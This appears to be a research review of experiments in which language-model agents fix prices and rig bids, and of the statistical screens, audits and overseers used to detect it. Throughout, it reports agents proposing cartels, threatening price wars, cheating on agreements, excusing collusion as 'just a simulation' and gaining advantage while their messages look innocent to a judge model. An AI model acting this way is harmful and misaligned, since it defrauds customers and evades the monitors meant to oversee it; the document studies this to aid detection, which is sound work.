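The result doesn't show whether the sellers were deterred by the threat of punishment or could no longer coordinate. The price with an overseer was close to the $87.71 that sellers reached without messages, as one would expect if the five-character limit had mostly prevented them from communicating. Separating the two explanations would require testing the warning and the limit separately.

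The overseer lowered the average price by $4.28 when sellers were under no pressure from the chief executive, but by only $0.10 when they were. Companies routinely give their agents profit targets, so an oversight scheme that works on agents without such targets may fail in practice.

### Price floors, rotation and private deals

In 2025, Lech Mazur ran a similar experiment with a wider range of models. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, with sealed bids and an optional chat channel that reached either side of the market. Mazur instructed each agent to maximise its own profit, explained how to send messages, and said that agents could stay silent. The instructions contained no hint about coordinating.

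When sellers could talk to each other, those running on models from every developer tested used the chance to fix prices. Many proposed a price floor and asked the others to agree. Some took turns winning, as human bidding rings do. In one game, a GPT-4o seller and another seller agreed that GPT-4o would win one round by asking 70 while the other asked 71, and that the other would win the next. A Grok 4 seller told another to sit out when trading wouldn't be profitable.

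Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored the conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 75% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 3. It was 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 23% for GPT-4o. Models that reason at length before answering tended to score higher. For instance, the share was 71% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 26% for its V3 model. The Claude models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

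Mazur also ran games in which sellers couldn't message other sellers and buyers couldn't message other buyers. Sellers and buyers then made deals with each other. A Claude Opus 4 seller asked 40 and arranged for a buyer to bid 64, so that they traded at the midpoint of 52. They repeated the deal six times.

Those deals depend on an artificial pricing rule. Because the price is the midpoint of the matched bid and ask, the pair can post extreme prices to make sure they are matched and still trade at the price they agreed on privately. If each seller received its own ask, this seller would have been paid 40. Counting every such deal as collusion is also odd. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices, and some of these agents used their deals to trade below rival sellers' price floors, which is how competition breaks a cartel.

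The percentages measure how often o3 judged the talk to be collusive. They don't show how much prices rose, because Mazur reports no comparison with games without chat. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, sellers could coordinate eagerly and still lose money. Another problem is that o3 was also one of the contestants. A model that negotiates openly will also score worse than one that colludes quietly. The instructions may have encouraged collusive talk, since they told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks.

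Even with those reservations, the experiment makes it hard to blame collusive talk on one unusual model or developer. It doesn't reliably rank the models.

### Tests from 2026

Mazur's results and those of Agrawal and colleagues come from models available in 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents pay the same wholesale price and each maximises its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had a wholesale cost of 10, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

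Round 3 is early compared with the 195 rounds that pairs without messages needed on average in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The models and games differ, but sellers who can message each other don't need to find a common price by trial and error. This advantage should matter more as the number of sellers grows.

Anthropic also removed all direct communication and found that agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. It calls this collusion too, but identical sellers who compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, just above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. It also doesn't report profits, the number of runs or the models used in this game, so the experiment is better evidence of how quickly the agents reached agreements than of how much harm those agreements did.

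According to Anthropic, competition between copies of a model can disappear because the copies behave alike. But similarity doesn't always help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same article, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

Other settings also suggest that agents use a channel to coordinate when they get one. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered two players in Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, a secret channel. They sent 1,869 messages over 31 games, and every type of collusive content the researchers searched for appeared in every game. In a two-seller pricing game, *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* found that communication amplified the agents' behaviour, including their habit of voicing concerns about collusion.

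#### Rival vending machines

The most varied evidence on newer models comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business. In the Arena version, several models operate machines at the same location and can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors did. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price. In the experiments without messages, researchers had to force a price cut to learn whether a rival would punish it.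 Here the agents threatened retaliation in writing, though they might not have carried it out.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and that Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals while GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

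Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which partly explains why it sent more coordination emails. After Andon Labs adjusted for email volume, Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double that of Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

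Fable 5 started cartels but finished behind both of its rivals. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* quotes an Andon founder as saying that Claude models love price cartels, and says GPT-5.5 won an Arena round simply by offering lower prices.

The roles changed about a month later in Andon's July test, which put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in charge of competing machines for a simulated year. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

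Sol could earn more by cheating, at least until the others responded. If the three had split the customers equally at $2.15, Sol would have made about 22 cents per customer who came to the machines. By charging $2.14, it would make 64 cents per customer if they all chose the cheapest drink.

Opus 5 broke the most truces, 11, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It had recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, including dividing up products. It also made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

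These tests confirm that models newer than those of 2025 still propose cartels. They also show how quickly a finding about one developer can go out of date, since GPT-5.5 wouldn't join a cartel but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one, though only to exploit those who agreed. A cartel whose members keep cheating harms customers less than one whose members keep to the agreement, and counting proposals doesn't distinguish the two.

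The models knew they were in a simulation, which makes the results harder to apply to real markets. Andon Labs found that models used this to excuse their conduct, but that Opus 4.8 also sometimes declined to collude because collusion might be punished in the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics when it refused.

### Telling models not to collude

The obvious remedy is to tell agents to obey competition law. Mazur left open whether this works, and researchers have since tested several versions, mostly in pricing games.

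*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on a market with the same benchmarks as Fish and colleagues' pricing game, a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. Profit gain is again scaled so that 0% is competition and 100% is perfect collusion.

| What the researchers changed | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (agents maximise profit) | $1.67 | 44% |
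| Warning that behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Instruction to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |
| Instruction to avoid collusion and penalties | $1.96 | 21% |
| Fines from a "warden" agent | $1.64 | 39% |
| Direct steering of the model's reasoning | $1.49 | 1% |

The instruction to avoid collusion cut the profit gain by more than half but raised the average price almost to the monopoly level. Both can happen if the firms charge different prices. If both had steadily charged $1.90, they would have earned nearly the full monopoly profit. If one charged $1.50 and the other $2.30, the average would still be $1.90, but most customers would buy from the cheaper firm, and the profit gain would be only about 11% under the game's standard demand formula.

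We can't tell from the average price alone whether customers were better or worse off. The firms may have charged very different prices, or both may have charged so much that they reduced their own profits. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes the results of its failed remedies as either continued collusion or irrational behaviour.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that the same kind of instruction pushed GPT-5 mini's prices below the competitive level. Such an instruction is a weak safeguard because its effects differ so much between models.

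Changing what agents earn has worked better in some tests. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) confirmed with DeepSeek-V3.1 that Fish and colleagues' profit text leads to higher prices than their undercutting text, though the prices were not as close to the monopoly level as with GPT-4. A written warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. When Garra instead subtracted the damages firms could expect to pay for overcharging from their payoffs, prices under the profit text fell close to the competitive level, and the gap between the two texts was no longer statistically significant. Adding a competitor that priced at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for the larger market.

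*Institutional AI* (2026) compared a rule with its enforcement more directly. Its agents chose how much to produce, as in Lin and colleagues' two-good market. One group had no governance, and another received an unenforced written constitution that forbade collusion and market division. For a third group, a monitoring system tracked each firm's conduct and imposed sanctions. Each round, these firms learned whether they were clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated, and how to recover their standing. Enforcement reduced collusion and the written ban did not, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

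The warden's fine in the table left profits nearly as high as before, so a fine doesn't always deter collusion. To do so, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain from colluding. For agents that can exchange messages, the closest test of this is still Agrawal and colleagues' overseer, which combined a legal warning with a real sanction and worked until the chief executive asked for higher margins.

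## What bid records can and cannot reveal

When agents send no messages, or investigators can't obtain them, the bids are the main evidence. Investigators can apply a screen, a statistical test that flags bids that look inconsistent with independent competition. *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications*, by Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, describes one kind of screen that looks for events that would be very unlikely unless firms had coordinated, and another that compares a market with similar ones elsewhere. In the 1980s, for example, organised crime rigged bids for large concrete contracts in New York City, and concrete cost 70% more there than in other US cities, a larger gap than the city's generally higher prices would usually explain.

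A screen can help investigators decide where to look, but it can't prove a conspiracy. In *Detecting Cartels*, Harrington writes that it is hard to imagine economic analysis alone discovering and convicting a cartel, but that it can help pick out industries that deserve closer inspection. High prices by themselves are hard to interpret because investigators seldom know what competitive prices would have been, so most of the screens below examine the pattern of bids.

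### Do the bids follow costs?

Competing contractors bid according to their own costs, so a firm that is far from the site or already busy bids higher. Once an investigator has accounted for such differences, the unexplained part of one firm's bid, called the residual, should not help predict another firm's residual. Bidding rings often break this pattern because the members who have agreed to lose submit phony high bids to make the auction look competitive.

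Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied a ring of this kind in state highway contracts. Several members bid on most jobs, but only one bid seriously on each job. The order of bids from lowest to highest was related to measures of cost among firms outside the ring, but not among the ring's higher bids. Researchers are still developing ways to find such bids, and *Recurrent losers* (2026) uses network analysis.

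Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, tested bids for road-surfacing contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. They proceeded as follows:

1. They divided each bid by the government engineer's estimate of the job's cost.
2. They predicted that ratio from the firm's distance to the site, its workload, its experience in the state, and its rivals' locations and spare capacity.
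3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual ratio to get the residual.
4. For each pair of firms, they calculated the correlation r between the residuals on the n contracts that both had bid for.

The test statistic is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3), where r is the correlation and n is the number of contracts both firms bid on. If two firms bid independently, the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Two firms that both bid on 67 contracts had a correlation of −0.52, which gives −4.66. A negative correlation makes sense for a ring, because one member has to bid high when the other bids low.

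Bajari and Ye could test 23 pairs of firms. Four pairs failed the first test, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. Three of those four had seldom bid against each other. A second test, which checked whether firms responded to their rivals' costs in the same way whoever the rivals were, flagged another pair. The owners of both firms in that pair had been punished for rigging bids in the 1980s.

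Even so, Bajari and Ye treat the suspicious pairs only as candidates for collusion. Many more pairs failed in their first attempt, before contractors pointed out that familiarity with a state's regulations affects costs. Two firms that rely on the same subcontractor's quote would also have correlated bids if the data left out the quote. Bajari and Ye calculated that collusion would imply profit margins far higher than two industry experts found plausible, and they found competition a much more likely explanation.

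A careful ring can also pass both tests by having every firm work out its competitive bid and add 10%, which leaves the residuals independent.

A platform that auctions tasks to AI agents may know their costs better than a highway department knows a contractor's, because it can meter the tokens they use. But the agents may not be able to predict those costs accurately when they bid. In Fradkin and Krishnan's tests, GPT-5.2 used nearly nine times as many tokens as it had predicted. An honest agent that bases its bid on such a forecast will appear to ignore its costs. Two agents that get their forecasts from the same model may also submit similar bids without colluding, as contractors may when they use the same subcontractor.

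### Prices that hardly move

Competitive prices rise and fall with costs, while a bidding ring may prefer to keep its agreed price fixed. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues compared prices before and after one bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. The average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices varied, rose by more than 200%. They then searched for areas of unusually stable petrol prices around Louisville between 1996 and 2002, and found none.

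This screen needs little data, but it could easily mislead an investigator who used it on language models. It would rank the Gemini firms in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that never moved from their unprofitable opening price as the most suspicious. Agents that pay a fixed price per token may also have costs so stable that their prices hardly change even when they compete.

### Missing bids just behind the winner

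Some signs of collusion can be detected without knowing the bidders' costs. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) examined about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan, where the lowest bidder won and was paid its bid. Very few losing bids were close to the winning one.

Such a gap means winners could have asked for more. If a firm that bids 100 would win just as often by bidding 101, it should bid 101, whatever its costs. More generally, raising a bid by 1% has to reduce the chance of winning by about 1% or more. Otherwise even a firm with no costs would gain from the increase, and a firm with costs would gain proportionally more. The rule holds on average across many auctions, whatever the firms know about each other and however their costs change.

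The losing firms also seemed to be giving up profit. A bid 2% lower would have won more than four times as often in both sets of auctions. High costs could explain why a firm didn't bid lower, but a firm whose costs were close to its bid would have had an especially strong reason to bid higher. Testing both changes together is therefore more powerful than testing either alone. In the city of Tsuchiura, where other evidence points to collusion, testing a small increase alone showed that at most 87% of the bids could have been competitive. Adding the 2% cut lowered this limit to as little as 40%, depending on the assumed minimum profit margin.

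Chassang and colleagues also tested the 30 busiest firms in each set of auctions. At 95% confidence, 18 of the municipal firms and 24 of the national ones must have bid uncompetitively at least some of the time. If all the firms had been competitive, one or two out of 30 might have failed the test by chance. Japan's competition authority investigated four rings during the period. In three of them, the gap behind the winning bid disappeared afterwards. Firms in the fourth initially denied the charges and seem to have carried on colluding.

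The screen requires fewer assumptions than most, but an investigator must still assume that winning one contract doesn't change a firm's costs for the next and that firms learn from past results. The screen also works better when agents are selling their work than when they are buying, because a seller's cost can't be less than zero, while a buyer's value for an item has no natural limit and the investigator has to assume one.

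Firms can also fail the test by making mistakes. Chassang and colleagues reply that uncompetitive bids are so common in their data that firms had plenty of chances to learn from their mistakes. This argument is weaker for language models, which can misapply the same rule every time they bid.

### Who wins when two bids nearly tie?

When two competing firms submit almost the same bid, either might have won, but members of a bidding ring usually decide the winner beforehand. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reviews several tests based on this difference.

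In one set of Japanese auctions, firms had to bid again if every first-round bid exceeded a secret reserve price. The lowest first-round bidder was lowest again more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first-round bids had been almost equal. But the second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about half the time. Differences in cost can't easily explain why only the lowest bidder kept its rank so consistently.

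*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) develops a related test that compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Repeated wins aren't suspicious in themselves, because a firm that already holds a contract may win again due to lower costs. But a cost advantage should show up in the firm's bid, so when two bids are almost equal, the current holder should win about half the time.

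School milk auctions in Ohio provide a check, because dairies around Cincinnati colluded in the 1980s by letting each other keep existing contracts. Elsewhere in Ohio, bidders who narrowly won and bidders who narrowly lost were about equally likely to have held the contract before. Around Cincinnati, roughly four in five narrow winners had held it, compared with one in five narrow losers.

### How many alarms are false?

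Suppose a platform runs 10,000 auctions, bidders have rigged 3% of them, and a screen flags 80% of the rigged auctions and 5% of the honest ones. *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, estimates that at least about 3% of public auctions in Indonesia were uncompetitive.

| | Auctions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged | 300 | 240 |
| Honest | 9,700 | 485 |
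| Total | 10,000 | 725 |

Only a third of the flagged auctions are rigged. If the screen flagged just 1% of honest auctions, 71% of the flagged auctions would be rigged, but a stricter threshold usually misses more rigged auctions as well. Comparing pairs of bidders produces more false alarms because there are so many pairs. A hundred honest agents form 4,950 pairs, and a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs would flag about 250 of them.

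False alarms are one reason suspicious bids seldom lead directly to legal action. Chassang and Kawai note that US law punishes agreements rather than tacit collusion, and that most usable evidence comes from ring members who confess in return for leniency. Warning firms that they have failed a screen may not stop them from colluding. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) found that firms in Japan that received such a warning later passed the screen but apparently went on colluding.

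### Signs of a shill bidder

Chen and colleagues labelled bidders on eBay Motors as shills based on signs such as loyalty to one seller, quick responses and small price increases, but they couldn't check how accurate the labels were. If their method caught 80% of shills and mislabelled 5% of honest bidders, the true share of shills would be 5.3% instead of about 9%, and slightly more than half of the bidders labelled as shills would be honest.

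Quick responses and small bid increases are less useful as signs of shill bidding when honest bidders are software. Any program can respond quickly, and GPT-5.4 agents in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* often improved their offers by a cent at a time. A seller can also place each shill bid under a new name, so that no single bidder appears repeatedly in that seller's auctions.

In a second-price auction, a seller who can see the bids may leave a clearer trace. The most profitable shill bid is just below the highest real one, so it narrows the gap between the top two bids, which a ring tends to widen. Suppose three honest bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 100. The gap between their top two bids averages 25 and is 1 or less in only about 3% of auctions. Three gaps that small in ten auctions would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time, but a seller who always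 shilled one unit below the top bid would produce one in every auction.

This is close to a best case for the investigator. The seller can hide by placing the shill bid halfway between the top two bids, which still captures half the possible gain. Honest bids can also be close together if the bidders have similar estimates of the item's worth, as copies of the same model might.

### Auditing an agent's own record

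An auditor with access to an agent's full record can ask more directly whether the agent could have earned more by systematically changing its bids. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes such an audit for pricing algorithms.

Suppose doing a task costs an agent 40. In 100 auctions, the agent and its only rival both ask for 70, so the agent wins half of them and earns 50 × 30 = 1,500. If it had asked for 69 each time, it would have won them all and earned 100 × 29 = 2,900. The difference of 1,400, or 14 per auction, is its regret for asking 70. The auditor finds the best replacement for each amount the agent asked for and adds up the regrets to get the agent's calibrated regret.

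The calculation keeps the rival's asks fixed, so an agent that holds back from undercutting to avoid retaliation will have high regret, while one that competes as well as it can will have little. The auditor doesn't have to prove an agreement or understand how the algorithm works. Hartline, Long and Zhang want any good algorithm to be able to pass, so they let developers add any data collection the audit requires, which slightly reduces performance.

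A weaker test compares the agent's earnings only with what the best single price would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that an opponent can manipulate some algorithms that pass this test into charging prices above the competitive level.

Auditing one seller isn't always enough. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an example in which prices are high even though neither seller makes threats. One seller uses a learning algorithm that has no regret. The other earns about 0.37 per round when it could earn nearly 1 by pricing just below the learner, so only an audit of that second seller would reveal a problem.

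The auditor also has to know or infer the agent's costs, and Hartline and colleagues show that an algorithm can pass the audit by overstating them. If the agent in the example claimed a cost of 68, it would appear to earn 50 × 2 = 100 by asking for 70 and 100 × 1 = 100 by asking for 69, so its regret would disappear. Metering the agent's token use would make some false claims harder to sustain, but a firm could still justify a higher cost by saying that its hardware had more valuable work to do.

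### Coordination that one record can't show

An audit of this kind would miss some coordination even if the auditor knew every cost. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers bidders whose individual records look exactly as they would under competition, and whose bids are unusual only in how they move together.

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each bid between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If their bids are always identical, the higher bid averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue even though each bidder still bids every amount equally often. If one bidder instead always bid 1 minus the other's bid, the higher bid would average 3/4, and the seller would earn more than under independent bidding.

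If coordinated bidders' individual records are statistically identical to those of honest bidders, a test that uses only one bidder's record can't detect the coordination. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag 5% of coordinated ones, however much data it has. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with eight bidders, two of them coordinated. After 20,000 rounds, tests on single bidders did no better than chance, while a test that compared pairs of bidders reliably detected the coordination.

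Regret audits can miss coordination for a different reason. Bidders who coordinate in this way have some regret, because they could earn more by changing their bids. But honest bidders have regret too, because their bids often vary for no good reason. In the simulations, coordinated bidders had less regret than equally variable honest ones, so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues haven't proved that this is always true. The result also depends on the unexplained variation in honest bids being noise rather than a sensible response to information the auditor lacks.

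### Do copies of a model bid alike?

Two firms might coordinate in this way without knowing it if they used the same model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three prompts, which made 60 agents, and had every agent bid on the same 200 synthetic orders. They then removed the part of each bid that they could predict from the six order features the agents saw, and calculated the correlation between the residuals of each pair of agents.

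At a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how random a model's output is), the average correlation was 0.053 between agents running the same model and 0.0001 between agents running different models. The same-model correlation had a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.078 and varied by developer, from −0.05 to 0.17. At the other four temperatures tested, the same-model interval included zero. Correlation tended to fall as the temperature rose, and it was practically zero at 1.0 and above.

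A correlation of 0.053 is so small that it shows up only in an average over many pairs, because chance alone typically moves the correlation of an independent pair by about 0.07 over 200 rounds. It would also cost a seller little. If two bidders' residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10, a correlation of 0.053 lowers the average winning bid by about 15 cents, while identical residuals would lower it by $5.64. Xu and colleagues don't use the experiment to estimate lost revenue. Many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones could behave differently.

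The correlation might be larger when agents have to estimate what an item is worth. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Spiro in which three independently developed models made forecasting errors with a correlation of 0.77–0.78. They suggest that forecasts resemble each other because the models are all predicting the same truth, while bidding strategies have no common target. In an auction of an item with a common value, agents need both a forecast of that value and a bidding strategy.

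### Why a longer record doesn't settle it

With enough rounds, comparing pairs of bidders can detect even a weak correlation between them, but that correlation indicates collusion only if honest bidders have none at all. Xu and colleagues measured how correlated ordinary bidders are in auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain. Firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid for the right to add their blocks to the chain. The data cover 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

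Many pairs were still strongly correlated after Xu and colleagues accounted for public information. The table shows results for the 55 pairs that met most often, as the test uses more of their rounds. The middle column gives the correlation that 5% of pairs would exceed by chance if all of them were independent, and the last column gives the correlation that 5% actually exceeded.

| Rounds used | Exceeded by 5% of pairs, by chance | Exceeded by 5% of pairs, in fact |
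|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

More data removes correlations that arise by chance, but it only makes estimates of the real ones more precise. Builders' bids may be correlated because the builders respond to the same private information, share infrastructure or belong to the same operator.

Much of the correlation came from single operators using several identities, which is legal. After Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could identify as sharing an operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time, 5% of the rest exceeded 0.50. A screen that flags no more than 5% of pairs would therefore need a threshold of at least 0.81, or 0.50 if it excludes the pairs with nearly simultaneous bids. Xu and colleagues estimate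 that five colluding builders could take 4.6% of sellers' revenue while keeping their correlation at about 0.50.

These thresholds are uncertain. The lower one depends on the assumption that builders who bid at the same moment share infrastructure, but some of them may be real competitors. All of the thresholds also depend on counting every remaining pair as honest, because nobody knows which pairs are. If some are colluding, the true level among honest bidders is lower. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they support the link between the two halves of the study by argument, since the builders don't run language models.

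### Counting decision-makers

In the Ethereum data, the pairs of identities with the highest correlations, up to 0.992, belonged to the same operators and almost never outbid each other. A screen for collusion would flag these lawful pairs first. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that separates such pairs from conspirators, so they propose that regulators instead ask how many independent decision-makers the market contains.

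The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated the highest bids are among bidders. It adds up the squares of the bidders' shares, which are based on how often each bidder had the highest bid during one day. Four equal bidders give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal bidders, which is four in this example.

| How the bidders are grouped | Groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent equal bidders |
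|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Identities with a known common operator together | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Also identities that bid alike | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A seller who saw 40 identities would greatly overestimate the competition. The count doesn't require proof of intent, and a conspiracy is counted the same way as a single owner with several false names.

But it depends on knowing who operates each builder. The available records identified the operators of only 24 builders in a sample of 48, and they can't identify a builder that has never won. Correlation can fill some of the gaps. A correlation threshold of 0.80 picked out 96% of the pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others, but only 24 pairs, from six operators, were known to share one. At a threshold of 0.90, grouping by correlation alone split one operator's five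 identities and merged two operators that the records listed as separate.

It is also unclear how to count the agents of firms that merely use the same model. With a correlation of 0.053, two such agents are nearly independent bidders, so counting them as one would exaggerate the concentration.

### What existing screens can still catch

Xu and colleagues' most striking result applies to tests that use one bidder's record, but cartel investigators have compared bidders with each other for decades. Xu and colleagues accept this and say their target is research on algorithmic collusion, which mostly examines whether prices are too high. Anyone who saw both records would notice identical bids, like those in the example where the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. Chassang and colleagues treat any substantial share of tied bids as uncompetitive, because either bidder could win far more often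 by improving its bid very slightly.

The high correlation among Ethereum builders may not be typical either. In Bajari and Ye's road contracts, the two other pairs of firms that had met more than 60 times had correlations of −0.15 and −0.19, neither significantly different from zero. If most honest pairs in a market are like that, a screen can use a much lower threshold than 0.50. Investigators can find out only by measuring ordinary bidders in each market, but a new market for AI agents may have no period of bidding known to be honest.

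Tests based on near-ties can work even when bids are highly correlated, because information that moves two honest bids up or down together doesn't explain why the same firm keeps winning when the bids are almost equal. But these tests rely on the ring having chosen its winner in advance. Agents that bid alike without choosing a winner would each win about half of their near-ties, just as honest competitors do.

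## What messages and stated reasoning can reveal

Messages can explain bidding patterns that are ambiguous from the bids alone. If one agent proposes a minimum price and another accepts it, an investigator no longer has to rule out shared costs, shared software or chance as the cause of the pattern. But the investigator first has to obtain the messages and then distinguish an agreement from ordinary conversation.

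### Who can read what

Auction operators can see every bid and any message sent through their own platform, but they usually can't see what agents send by other routes. When agents belong to different firms, operators also can't normally see the agents' stated reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do.

| Evidence | Who normally has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
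| Bids and results | The operator | Whether the bids fit independent competition |
| Messages on the auction platform | The operator | Offers, acceptances and threats |
| Messages sent elsewhere | The firms and their service providers | The same |
| Instructions and stated reasoning | Each agent's firm or its model provider | What the firm asked for, and how the agent explained its choices |

Researchers have been able to see much more than a real auction operator would. The overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' double auction could read every message between sellers because the researchers ran all the agents and provided their only channel. A real operator could require bidders to talk only on its platform, but it couldn't read the messages of a ring that held its knockout auction by email.

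### Comparing talk with action

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion separately from what agents say and from what they do. The agents work as a team. In one setting, each agent represents a software engineer and picks at most one task from a shared list, knowing its own cost for every task. The team earns points for finishing tasks, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for high costs and for two agents claiming the same task. The agents discuss their plans before they choose.

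Some of the agents, usually two, form a coalition that might favour itself over the rest. To measure this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same, minus what it did earn. Then

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose the two members of a coalition could have earned 1 and 3 more points, an average of 2, while the other agents could have earned an average of 5 more. The coalition's advantage is the difference, 3. That could be luck, so Nakamura and colleagues compare it with the result when the same team faces the same problem without a private channel.

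A language model, GPT-5.4, rates the conversations from 0 to 5 on whether the agents colluded, whether they tried to tamper with other agents' decisions, and whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate anyone. The judge score is the average of the three ratings.

The main experiment covered 19 models. In one version, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel but no hint to collude. In the other, they received the channel and an instruction to maximise their joint reward.

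| Compared with no private channel | Private channel only | Also told to maximise joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first column is weak evidence that agents help themselves without saying anything suspicious. Only 11 of the 19 models went up. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time.

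The averages suggest that a private channel alone reliably changed how the agents talked but didn't reliably change who gained. The judge score rose by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71), while coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Over 50 runs, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), while its judge score rose by only 0.13. However, Nakamura and colleagues picked this model because its advantage had been high in the first ten runs, and they added to those runs instead of starting afresh, so the true effect is probably smaller.

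### Plans that fail and gains without plans

Nakamura and colleagues call it direct collusion when a coalition's gains and the signs of collusion in its conversation both rise, and hidden collusion when the coalition gains but its conversation looks innocent. They call it attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", when agents plan to collude but don't act on the plan.

Agents running Kimi K2 are an example of the last kind. Even when the coalition could choose its tasks first, they gained little and didn't take the better tasks available to them. Other coalitions lacked the power to carry out their plans. In a simulated hospital, coalitions of ordinary departments often failed, while those that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually succeeded.

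When coalitions that controlled the supplies pursued their own reward, they usually did better than the other agents, while the hospital as a whole performed about as well as it did with honest agents. An operator that monitored only total performance would have missed the coalitions.

### Teammates and rivals

Because these agents share a task, collusion among them is harder to define than among rival bidders. Nakamura and colleagues present one private message as an example of unprompted collusion. In it, an agent claims a task that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner, and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground". This is sensible planning within a team, but two competing contractors who exchanged the same message would be dividing the market.

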